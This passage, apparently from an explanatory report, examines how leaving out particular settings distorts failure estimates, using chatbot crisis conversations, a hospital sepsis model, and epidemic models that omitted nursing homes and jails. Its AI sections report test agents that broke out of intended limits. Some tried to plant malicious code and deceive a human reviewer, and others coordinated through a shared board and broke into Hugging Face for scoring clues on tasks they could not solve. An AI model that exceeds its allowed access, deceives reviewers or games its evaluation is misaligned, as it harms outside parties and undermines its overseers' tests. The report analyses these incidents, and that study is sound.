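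News stories and mandatory reports were unlikely to match perfectly because they record different events. A news story may concern a car that blocked a fire engine, while a mandatory report may concern a scratched bumper. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to use press coverage to estimate how a failure rate changes over time. When the researchers divided incidents by mileage, the rate appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but that decline could easily have been due to chance.

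The same difficulty affects comparisons between settings. Suppose the invented chatbot failed in 0.1% of its conversations with people in crisis and 0.1% of its conversations with everyone else. It would produce 10 crisis failures and 990 ordinary ones. If journalists reported every crisis failure but only one in a hundred ordinary failures, about half of the reported failures would come from a setting with 1% of the use. Readers would see a strong cluster even though the failure rate was the same in both settings.

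Striking cases get more attention, and the database contains relatively few minor ones. A cluster of reported failures may therefore reflect frequent failures, severe failures or close observation. For some systems, such as deepfakes, nobody can count the uses, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of users who had marked the relevant software as a favourite on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

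### Chatbots, people in crisis and long conversations

Chatbot developers can count both uses and failures, because the conversations take place on their own systems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.05% of messages.

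The two percentages differ because a person in crisis also sends messages about other things. To calculate an exposure share, an evaluator has to decide whether to count each message, each conversation or each person's use over a week. Both figures are well below the 1% in the running example, but even at the smaller one, most of the invented chatbot's harm would still occur in the crisis setting. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

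Less is known about how often ChatGPT fails in conversations about self-harm and suicide. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult ones, OpenAI's automated grading found that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause trouble, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate for people in crisis. The 12.5% failure rate in the independent test by Yu and colleagues also can't be applied to everyone who shows signs of suicidal thinking, because the test's scenarios about suicide attempts cover a much narrower group.

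Failures in this setting are hard to compare with failures in ordinary use because they are different kinds of events. A chatbot can't miss a threat of suicide in a conversation about recipes, for example. An evaluator could define failure as any answer that an expert would reject and grade both kinds of conversation that way, but neither OpenAI's figures nor the test by Yu and colleagues includes such a comparison. They are strong evidence that the setting is high-stakes, but they don't show whether chatbots fail more often there.

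In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a helpline when they first mention suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI is comparing the same failure in short and long conversations, and a claim about failure rates needs that kind of comparison. It gave no numbers, but it had access to the conversations and little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

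OpenAI published the statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Earlier in August, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break. In September it added parental controls and began to redirect some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. By October it was reporting reliability above 95% in long conversations, again on its own test, which it had designed to be hard.

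People in distress may well talk to a chatbot for hours, so the two settings probably overlap. If safeguards are weakest in long conversations about suicide, a test made up of single questions about suicide would miss the worst results, and so would a test of long conversations about programming.

### A hospital model for predicting sepsis

An older case, from medicine, has much better counts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when it was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

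In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and measured an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of these (67%), even though it issued alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the patients it correctly identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

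In this case, the failures, the uses and a comparison are all available, and the failure rate was clearly higher than Epic's figures had led hospitals to expect. Some of the gap may come from measurement, because Epic relied partly on billing codes to decide who had sepsis when it developed the model, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The Michigan study also covered only one hospital system. But Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's performance varied among nine hospitals in a single network.

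In a follow-up study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. It performed well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did about as well as guessing when they counted only predictions from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model had apparently learned to recognise the tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

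This closely resembles the chest drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in X-rays. Here too, the model did worst on patients doctors had not yet identified, for whom a missed alert could do the most harm.

The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That may help with differences between hospitals, but the other problem would remain if the new model still relied on doctors' decisions.

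### Agents with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had complete records of a failure in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that prevent misuse.

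AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

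The number of actions is a poor guide to how often this happens, because most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort. Counting runs is better, and gives a failure rate of 8.2%. The rate differed sharply between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Failure rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
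| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The runs were not independent, although they should have been. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left, so one failure could make another more likely. The difference between 21% and 3% is therefore less certain than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

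AISI identified several possible causes. The challenge was hard, and errors in the setup of some runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The setup errors can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The agents needed open internet access for these particular actions, since they could not have reached anyone without a connection. But AISI did not run the same challenge with the filters on, or with clear instructions about what was off limits, so nobody can tell from these runs how much open access, missing filters and the lack of clear instructions each contributed to the failures. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It is also unsure when, or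 how fully, the agents understood that their targets were real.

The public can't use these models in the configurations that AISI tested, but AI companies and their testing partners do run models with fewer restrictions, so the exposure share is tiny but not zero. AISI placed the case alongside recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or other settings with privileged access. A risk estimate based only on customers' use would omit these settings.

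Nobody was watching the agents for this behaviour. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun restricting internet access within its hacking challenges, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

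Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts followed by expert reading, so the count of failures is probably close to complete, which is rare for an AI incident. Earlier tests had not received the same scrutiny, and AISI is now auditing them for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until the audit is finished, the July runs could look exceptional partly because they were reviewed more closely.

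## What did epidemic models miss by leaving out nursing homes and jails?

In the spring of 2020, governments used mathematical models to forecast how many people COVID-19 would kill and how many deaths their restrictions might prevent. Critics pointed out that some of the most influential models averaged nursing homes and jails into the general population instead of treating them as separate places. Only a small share of people live in these congregate settings, but they live close together, so the virus could spread quickly inside, and staff, visitors and released prisoners could carry it back out.

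Critics who studied nursing homes worried mainly about deaths among residents and about misleading statistics, while those who studied jails made the bolder claim that most of the extra deaths would occur outside the jails.

### How the models worked

Many epidemic models divide a population into compartments and calculate how many people move from one to the next each day. The standard version, the SEIR model, has four compartments. Susceptible people can catch the disease, exposed people have caught it but can't yet pass it on, infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune.

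KhudaBukhsh, Khalsa and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 dynamics in an Ohio prison*, set out its equations. If S, E, I and R are the shares of the population in each compartment, then:

daily change in S = −β × S × I

daily change in E = β × S × I − α × E

daily change in I = α × E − γ × I

daily change in R = γ × I

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everybody is susceptible, α is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assume people stay infectious for 5.6 days on average, which makes γ about 0.18 per day.

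The product S × I is correct only if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In such a model, a nursing-home resident is as likely to catch the virus from a schoolchild across the state as from the person in the next bed.

With β at 0.45 per day, one infectious person would infect about 2.5 others over 5.6 days if everybody were susceptible. This is the basic reproduction number, R0. As people become immune, the number each case infects falls in proportion to the share still susceptible. Once 60% are immune, each case infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person, and beyond that point the epidemic shrinks. The general formula for this herd-immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0.

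Modellers often relax the mixing assumption by dividing the population by age and giving each pair of age groups its own contact rate. This lets them estimate the effect of closing schools, for example. But in the model, an 85-year-old in a nursing home still has the same contact rates as one who lives alone.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Pillemer, Subramanian and Hupert (2020) argued in a JAMA commentary, *The Importance of Long-term Care Populations in Models of COVID-19*, that leaving nursing homes and other long-term care facilities out of epidemic models was a serious mistake. By 28 May 2020, 40 US states had published figures on COVID-19 deaths in these facilities. In 34 of those states, the facilities accounted for at least 40% of all COVID-19 deaths.

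The commentary named two models as examples, one from Imperial College London and one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Both allowed for the greater danger to older people, but neither treated care homes as a separate setting with its own contact rates and course of infection. Care-home residents were counted only as part of the general population, and their deaths as part of the overall death toll.

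Pillemer and colleagues described several ways nursing homes differ from the wider community. Residents are frail, often have several illnesses and live too close together to keep their distance. Staff wash and dress one resident after another, and in 2020 they often lacked protective equipment. Some worked in several homes, and some had so little paid leave that they had reason to come to work ill.

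Pillemer and colleagues expected two consequences. The first was that policymakers might send nursing homes too little help, or send it too late, because the models gave no separate forecast for them. New Jersey had analysed its care homes separately in March 2020, and Pillemer and colleagues say this led the state to restrict visits and ship nearly 11 million kits of protective equipment.

The second was that policymakers might misread the trend in the community. States were using deaths per county to decide when to reopen, and one nursing home outbreak could make a county look dangerous even when few people outside the home were dying. Suppose a county has 20,000 people, 100 of whom live in its only nursing home. In one month, 15 residents die of COVID-19 and one person dies elsewhere. The county's death rate is 80 per 100,000, but outside the home it is 5 per 100,000. The county might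 therefore keep its shops closed, even though this would do little to stop the outbreak in the home.

Pillemer and colleagues also suggested that care homes may need a different kind of model. SEIR models produce smooth curves, but cases in a care home can jump suddenly. New Jersey reported that "adaptive growth models", which allow for such jumps, had predicted cases in its facilities better than SEIR models had. The commentary gives thin evidence for this, citing only the state's own website and no error figures for either kind of model.

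A model can keep the four compartments and still produce sudden jumps. In a home with 100 residents, chance matters a great deal, because one infected carer may infect nobody or a dozen people. In *Inclusive health*, a study of jails and prisons, Greenhalgh and Provencher (2022) let each infection happen at random and ran every scenario 10,000 times. This supports modelling care homes separately more than it supports abandoning compartments.

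The 40% figure covers only the first months of the pandemic, and the share could change as more people died elsewhere. It also combines residents' higher risk of catching the virus with their higher risk of dying once infected. And it doesn't measure how much the virus spread from nursing homes to the community, since a home could account for half of a county's deaths without infecting anyone outside.

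### A jail and the county around it

Spillover was central to the criticism about leaving out jails. In April 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns to reduce imprisonment, published a projection titled *New Model Shows COVID-19 Death Toll is 100,000 Higher Than Current Projections*. It built on a model of a single county by three academics, Nina Fefferman, Eric Lofgren and Kristian Lum, working with ACLU analysts. Lum later led the study of "trick tests" for language models.

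The county was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has about 1.2 million people. Its jail holds about 2,500, or 0.2% of the population. The researchers kept the SEIR compartments and added one for people in hospital. They divided the population into children, low-risk adults, high-risk adults, elderly people and jail staff, and placed each person in the community, the jail, the court system or the processing centre where police take people after arrest.

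People in the model move between these places at rates based largely on county records. Police arrest about 100 people a day and 40 of them go to jail, where they stay for 62 days on average. About 150 people a day travel between the jail and the courts. The 384 officers work eight-hour shifts and spend the rest of the day in the community.

The results depend heavily on how many contacts people have inside. The researchers assumed that people have three times as many contacts in jail as in the community, and six times as many in processing and in court, based on qualitative evidence rather than measurement. Some evidence supports the jail figure. Reinhart and Chen (2021), in *Association of Jail Decarceration and Anticontagion Policies With COVID-19 Case Growth Rates*, cite an estimate that R0 was 8.44 in one large urban jail. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues give estimates of 2 to 3 for the original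 virus outside prisons in the United States, so R0 in the jail was roughly three to four times as high.

The researchers simulated 180 days. These are the totals from their tables:

| | No social distancing | Distancing in the community | Distancing and 90% fewer arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the community | 926,108 | 450,621 | 349,306 |
| Deaths in the community | 12,133 | 4,546 | 2,967 |
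| Infections in jail | 4,949 | 7,421 | 1,682 |
| Deaths in jail | 79 | 106 | 27 |

Distancing halved infections in the community but raised them by 50% in the jail. A likely reason is that without distancing, most people caught the virus early, so many of those arrested later were already immune. With distancing, the jail kept receiving people who could still catch it.

In the table, cutting arrests by 90% prevented 22% of community infections. In the text of the published article, however, there were only 39,965 community infections under distancing, and the same cut in arrests reduced them by 66%. The smaller epidemic seems more consistent with the county's record, because the researchers say they tuned the model to the 174 deaths that had occurred by mid-June. They add that the jail's share of infections will be larger where the surrounding community has its outbreak under control. Still,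 a reader can't tell from the article whether the jail accounted for about a fifth of the community's infections or most of them.

A less obvious result was that releasing people faster without reducing arrests made the outbreak in the community worse. New arrivals continued to catch the virus in jail, and the faster releases sent them home while they could still spread it. The number of people in jail on a given night is therefore not enough to estimate the risk to the community, which also depends on how many pass through.

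The ACLU used data from more than 1,200 midsize and large jail systems for its national projection. The communities around those jails hold 90% of the US population. According to The Root's *New COVID-19 Model Predicts Failure to Reduce Jails*, the inputs included each county's daily arrests and releases and how far the virus had already spread in the region. The ACLU concluded that if a model without jails predicted 100,000 deaths, the true number could be almost twice as high. Good Morning America reported that officials at the time expected closer to 60,000 deaths.

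The extra deaths were those the ACLU thought a drastic reform could prevent. If police arrested people only for the most serious 5% of crimes and jails doubled their release rate, the reform could save up to 23,000 people in jail and 76,000 outside. About three-quarters of the projected benefit therefore depended on the model's estimate of spillover.

### An invented population with two groups

A much smaller model can show how a setting with 1% of the people might change the course of an epidemic. Suppose a million people include 10,000 who live in facilities such as jails or nursing homes. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, the average case infects the following numbers of people:

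| | People infected in the community | People infected in facilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case in the community | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.905 |
| A case in a facility | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Weighting each row by its share of the population gives an average of 0.99 × 0.905 + 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.93. This is below 1, so it suggests that the epidemic will die out. To check, suppose that 1,000 people in the community have the virus and nobody in the facilities does. Each new generation of cases follows from the one before:

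new community cases = 0.9 × community cases + 0.5 × facility cases

new facility cases = 0.005 × community cases + 3 × facility cases

| Generation | Community cases | Facility cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 5 | 905 |
| 2 | 813 | 20 | 832 |
| 3 | 741 | 63 | 804 |
| 4 | 698 | 191 | 890 |
| 5 | 724 | 578 | 1,302 |

The total falls for three generations, much as the average predicts. By then the outbreak in the facilities has tripled several times, and it soon makes up most of the total. As long as few people are immune, the growth of the whole epidemic approaches a tripling per generation.

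That multiplier is the reproduction number for the two groups together. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, calculate it as the dominant eigenvalue of the "next-generation matrix", a table of who infects whom like the first one above. In this case it is the larger solution, λ, of:

(λ − 0.9) × (λ − 3) = 0.5 × 0.005

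The correct average is 3.0. The figure of 0.93 was wrong because it weighted each group by its share of the population, while an epidemic's growth depends on each group's share of the cases. Once the pattern settles, about 81% of new cases are in facilities, so the average is 0.19 × 0.905 + 0.81 × 3.5, which is 3.0.

The facilities also keep the virus spreading outside. Each facility case infects an average of 0.5 people in the community, and each community case infects 0.9 more, so one facility case leads to 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5 community cases. If the community lowered its reproduction number to 0.5, the total would be only 1, so the damage from spillover depends on conditions outside the facilities as well as inside.

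A reproduction number of 3.0 applies only at the start of this epidemic, because the virus soon runs out of residents to infect. When two-thirds of the residents are immune, a facility case infects one other resident on average, and the outbreak inside then shrinks. Even if the virus reached all 10,000 residents, those cases would lead to no more than about 50,000 in the community. The original 1,000 community cases and the community cases that followed from them would add about 10,000. The total would be at most about 70,000, or 7% of the population.

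A modeller who used the average of 0.93 would miss the outbreak, while one who applied the two-group figure of 3.0 to everyone would calculate a herd-immunity threshold of 67% and greatly overestimate the epidemic's size. To forecast that size, a modeller has to track the number of susceptible people in each group separately.

Marion Correctional Institution, a prison in Ohio, recorded its first case among prisoners on 3 April 2020 and tested every prisoner on 16 April. By 20 April, it had identified infections in 1,950 of its 2,453 prisoners, or 79%. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues calculated that a single infected prisoner could have started an outbreak that fast only if R0 was above 14. With an R0 of 3, more than 563 prisoners would have had to be infected at the start. Alternatively, the virus could have been spreading unnoticed for weeks. The available data don't show which explanation is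 right.

Jails don't run out of people to infect as quickly, because new people keep arriving. Reinhart and Chen cite an estimate that 55% of the US jail population turned over every week. Greenhalgh and Provencher simulated two facilities that each held 800 people and did no testing or quarantine. The average stay was 25 days in one, which is typical of a jail, and 2.6 years in the other, which is typical of a state prison. The prison had about 750 to 770 infections in a year, close to one for each place. The jail had 1,560 to 2,020, depending on the size of the surrounding community.

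Allegheny County's simulated jail held 2,500 people at a time, but 40 more arrived each day, so about 9,700 would have spent time there over the 180 days. That is how it could have 7,421 infections. If the facilities in the invented example were jails, the limit of 70,000 cases would no longer apply.

### Did the virus spread out of jails and prisons?

There is good evidence that the virus spread quickly inside jails and prisons. Reinhart and Chen report that these facilities accounted for 90 of the 100 largest known clusters in the United States on 1 September 2020. It is harder to establish how much of the infection outside came from them, partly because the virus also spread from the community into the facilities.

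A wedding in Maine in August 2020 led to more than 177 infections. One guest, an employee of York County Jail, worked five shifts in a row with symptoms, according to Wallace, Eason and colleagues (2021), in *Is There a Temporal Relationship between COVID-19 Infections among Prison Staff*. Investigators linked 82 later cases among prisoners, staff and their families to the jail. The virus had therefore entered the jail from the community, spread inside and reached people outside again.

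Wallace and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in 63 federal prisons between March and December 2020. When the infection rate among staff was 1% higher, infections among prisoners were later 0.24% higher. A 1% higher rate in the surrounding county was associated with 0.66% more infections among prisoners. The county rate still predicted infections among prisoners when no staff member had tested positive, possibly because staff without symptoms were bringing in the virus.

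LeMasters, Ranapurwala and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 community spread and consequences for prison case rates*, found weaker evidence of the same pattern in North Carolina. In the summer of 2020, after a county reached high community spread, the rate of active cases in its prisons rose by about 119 per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4 to a rise of 241, so the result may be due to chance.

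They also compared counties with and without prisons. Cases outside prisons rose at almost exactly the same rate in both, and they concluded that prisons had not affected case rates in surrounding counties. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, since counties differ in many other ways and the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. It also concerns prisons rather than jails. Prisoners in North Carolina were serving longer sentences than people in jail, and the prisons had suspended visits and work release, so few people except staff went in and out.

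Reinhart and Chen conducted the best test of the claim about jails, using data from 1,605 counties from January to mid-November 2020. They compared each county with itself over time to see whether cases grew more slowly two weeks after its jail population fell. They estimated that an 80% reduction in the jail population would have been associated with a 2.0% reduction in daily case growth (confidence interval 0.8% to 3.1%).

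The figure appears to mean percentage points, because the regression measures effects on the growth rate. If a county's cases were growing by 5% a day, they would grow by 3% instead, and after two weeks its total would have risen by about 51% rather than 98%. The association was also much stronger in densely populated counties, as one would expect if jails were spreading the virus through crowded neighbourhoods.

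Other results in the study are a reason for caution. Mass releases from jail were associated with a 3.1-point reduction in growth, more than the estimate for emptying jails by 80%. Yet the jail population fell by only about 5% with these releases, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Turnover might explain part of this, but local governments that released prisoners may also have taken other precautions. Closing restaurants was associated with faster growth, probably because counties closed them when outbreaks were getting worse.

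The same regression linked bans on nursing-home visits to a 7.3-point reduction in daily case growth, the largest of any policy. This fits the argument of Pillemer and colleagues that care homes mattered, but the reduction is more than twice the average growth rate over the whole period, which was about 3% a day. States may have introduced the bans early, when cases were growing fastest and growth was about to slow for other reasons. Reinhart and Chen say that their method can't establish cause. Their results make spillover from jails more plausible but don't show that it could double the national death toll.

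### Why is the ACLU's projection hard to score?

Death counts offer a simple check on the ACLU's projection for jails. The ACLU thought that drastic reform could save up to 23,000 people in jail, which implies it expected at least that many to die there without it. Citing the COVID Prison Project, which tracked cases among incarcerated people, LeMasters and colleagues report at least 2,574 deaths in state and federal prisons by September 2021. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues put deaths among all incarcerated people at close to 3,000 by October 2022, about one-eighth of the projection for jails alone.

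The two numbers measure different things. Neither source reports jail deaths separately, and reporting by jails was poor. A count of deaths in custody also leaves out people who caught the virus in jail and died after going home. These gaps probably make the recorded figure too low, but they are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Some of the difference may come from how deadly the academics assumed the virus to be. In their model, 11.8% of infected high-risk adults needed hospital treatment and a third of those died, so about 4% of high-risk infections were fatal. Across the whole simulated jail, 106 of 7,421 infections were fatal, or 1.4%. The national figures are fewer than 3,000 deaths in more than 600,000 recorded cases, or about 0.5%. The national rate includes the period after vaccines became available, and the academics had to choose their values when data were scarce. But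 if the ACLU used similar values nationwide, its estimate of deaths in jail would have been too high for the pandemic as a whole.

The projection also described what would happen if jail populations did not fall, and they were already falling. According to the ACLU of Texas, that state's jail population fell 14.7% during March 2020, before the projection came out. The ACLU said that Colorado had already reduced its jail population by 31%, a change the ACLU expected to save 1,100 lives. A low death count therefore can't show that the projection was wrong, because the reductions may have prevented the projected deaths.

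The ACLU was itself working to change the condition. It and its state affiliates had filed more than 145 lawsuits and kept over 37,000 people out of jail, according to *ACLU: Modeling and Implementing Decarceration Strategies to Protect Communities from COVID-19*, a page from the University of North Carolina's law journals. The more the campaign succeeded, the less the outcome could show whether the original warning was accurate.

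The ACLU had a stake in the result, and Fefferman and Lofgren were serving as unpaid expert witnesses in legal cases that relied on their results. This doesn't make the model wrong, and they published their code, so others could rerun it with different assumptions. But the ACLU chose the scenario for its headline, which compared an ambitious reform with no change.

The national death toll eventually passed 200,000, but this doesn't confirm the projection either. Forecasts without jails could have been too low for many reasons, including later waves and weaker restrictions than modellers expected. Testing the larger part of the claim, the 76,000 deaths outside jails, would require knowing which community infections began with a person who caught the virus in jail. No national count of those infections exists, and comparing counties can only suggest a rough answer.

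### When leaving out a setting makes the forecast too high

The ACLU argued that omitting jails made forecasts too low. Forecasts can also be too high, and the invented two-group population can produce both errors. Between generations 4 and 5, total cases rise by 46%. A modeller who had only the totals would conclude that each case was infecting about 1.46 others and that the virus was spreading fast everywhere. But each community case was still infecting only 0.9 others in the community.

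The same modeller would have expected the epidemic to fade away if they had used data from the first few generations. The direction of the error therefore depends on when the data come from and whether they include the facilities. Spillover from the facilities would make community cases start to rise in generation 5, but an analyst who left out facility cases might look for the cause in shops or schools.

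Differences in how many contacts people have can also lower the herd-immunity threshold. Britton and colleagues modeled a population with six age groups and three levels of social activity within each. Half the people in each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. With an R0 of 2.5, the standard threshold is 60%. When the virus spread through the model population under restrictions, infecting 43% was enough to prevent a second wave. Most of the reduction came from differences in activity, since age groups alone lowered the threshold only to about 56%.

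The threshold falls because the most active people tend to catch the virus first and, once immune, no longer pass it on. In the model, 78% of the most active teenagers became infected, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60. Vaccinating people at random would not reach the most active people first, so the threshold for vaccination would remain at 60%. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and presented 43% as an illustration rather than an estimate.

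Gomes (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity*, argues that the models guiding public health policy forecast too much disease and overestimate what interventions achieve because they leave out much of the variation between people. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* describes an extreme case in which the herd immunity threshold is only about 8% for an R0 of 2.5, because the most susceptible people catch the virus first and those who remain are much harder to infect.

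The main reply is that these results depend on the same people having many contacts throughout the epidemic. Hot Air's *The false promise of herd immunity for COVID-19* (2020) quotes the epidemiologist Samuel Scarpino, who said the low estimates might not hold if anybody could become a superspreader. A man who infects thirty people at a wedding may see almost nobody for the next month, and his immunity then does little to slow the virus. Tkachenko (2020) draws the same distinction and concludes that only lasting differences between people determine the eventual outcome. A later version, Tkachenko (2021), describes how differences that change over time can temporarily suppress an epidemic. A community could mistake such a pause for herd immunity.

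Neither side of this argument fully describes congregate settings. Nursing home residents have lasting differences in exposure, but most of their contacts are with one another and with staff. Immunity among residents would protect the home but do little for people elsewhere. Immunity among carers who work in several homes would probably do more, because they could otherwise carry the virus between homes.

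Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, agree that differences in susceptibility reduce the size of an epidemic but call the effect "almost impossible to measure". So a modeller can know that an average is too high without knowing how far to lower it.

Later events give little support to the expectation that a low herd immunity threshold would end the pandemic. The Conversation's *COVID is running rampant in China but herd immunity remains elusive* notes that the virus persisted in the United Kingdom even though roughly 80% to 95% of people had antibodies. This isn't a clean test of the models, because antibodies don't guarantee protection from infection and Britton and colleagues had assumed that immunity would last. If immunity fades, people become susceptible again, and a community that has passed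 the threshold can fall back below it.

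## How far does the lesson from epidemic models apply to AI?

The case for modelling nursing homes and jails separately rests on four premises. A model can fit the total for a whole population and be wrong about one setting within it. That setting can behave differently in kind from the rest. Problems there can spread to the rest. Protecting that setting requires separate measures. An evaluator can ask whether each premise also holds for an AI system and the settings where people use it.

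Kristian Lum worked on both the jail model behind the ACLU's projection and the study of "trick tests" for language models, but the "trick tests" study doesn't discuss epidemics. The comparison is an analogy, and some of its premises carry over to AI better than others.

### A correct total can hide a bad part

This premise holds for AI, as the running example shows. It does not depend on epidemic models because it is a property of averages.

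Leaving out a setting causes a different kind of error in each field, though. In an epidemic model, today's cases produce tomorrow's, so a mistake about jails grows as the forecast runs, as in the invented population with two groups. A benchmark measures performance on the tasks it contains. Its score can be exactly right about those tasks, and it becomes a forecast only when someone uses it to predict performance elsewhere.

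If failures in one setting don't cause failures in another, the error from omitting a setting also stays proportional to the number of conversations. In the running example, a benchmark without crisis conversations understates harm per conversation by a factor of 51, whether the system has had a thousand conversations or a million. An omitted AI setting usually just adds its own harm to the total, unlike a jail omitted from an epidemic model, which can change the course of the epidemic.

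AI evaluation has a different problem with time, because both the system and its users change between test and use. Waymo's cars started to drive past school buses after one software release, and mileage from before the release could not have revealed the fault. Users also change, partly in response to the system, as when a chatbot becomes known as a good listener. Epidemic modellers had to deal with changing behaviour too, but they received new case counts every day and could correct their forecasts. A benchmark score, by contrast, describes only the version that was tested and stays out of date until someone runs the test again.

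### Do settings differ in kind or only in degree?

Pillemer and colleagues doubted that care homes differed from other settings only in degree. If an AI deployment setting differed only in degree, an evaluator could test the system in an easier setting and multiply the result. For example, if crisis conversations always had 50 times the ordinary failure rate, an evaluator could multiply the ordinary rate by 50 instead of testing crisis conversations again.

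The lesson from epidemic models applies to AI in some settings, because models can rank differently from one setting to another. Lum and colleagues found that models' bias rankings differed between writing tasks, as did the relationship between a model's size and its bias. Multiplying every model's score by the same factor cannot account for these differences, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The researchers concluded that each use needs its own test of bias. Rankings on mathematics benchmarks mostly agree, however, so an evaluator has to check each pair of settings rather than assume that they differ.

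OpenAI has reported a more recent difference, which may be one of degree. In August 2026, it described a new test of how often a model tries to break into computer infrastructure while working on hacking tasks. OpenAI said this propensity "could" fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that the company uses for ChatGPT. The reduction may be smaller in other cases, and OpenAI had an interest in reassuring its customers.

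Still, a difference of that size would make a pooled rate useless. Suppose the rate was 10% in the laboratory and 0.1% in the product, and an evaluator ran half the tests in each. The average would be about 5%, half the laboratory rate and 50 times the product rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI developed that test after a July 2026 incident, which bears most directly on whether a problem in one setting can spread to the others. The company had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a specific software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access.

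The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible, though nobody intended this. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software service, and used it as a message board. Some also found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test would be scored.

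OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

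The incident leaves little doubt that harm can spread beyond an AI setting. No customer took part in the test, so its exposure share in a count of customer use would be zero, yet it ended in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. The harm didn't reach everyone, though, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. The break-in was more like a jail infecting a neighbour than a jail starting an epidemic across the whole county.

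### Did the attack spread from agent to agent?

A person who caught COVID-19 from a released prisoner was not only harmed but could also infect someone else. The equivalent for AI would be one agent's misbehaviour causing another agent to misbehave when it otherwise would not have. Agents can also misbehave in the same way because they share a disposition, without influencing each other. A thousand calculators with the same fault will give the same wrong answer without being connected, and hundreds of copies of one model might each attack Hugging Face for the same reason.

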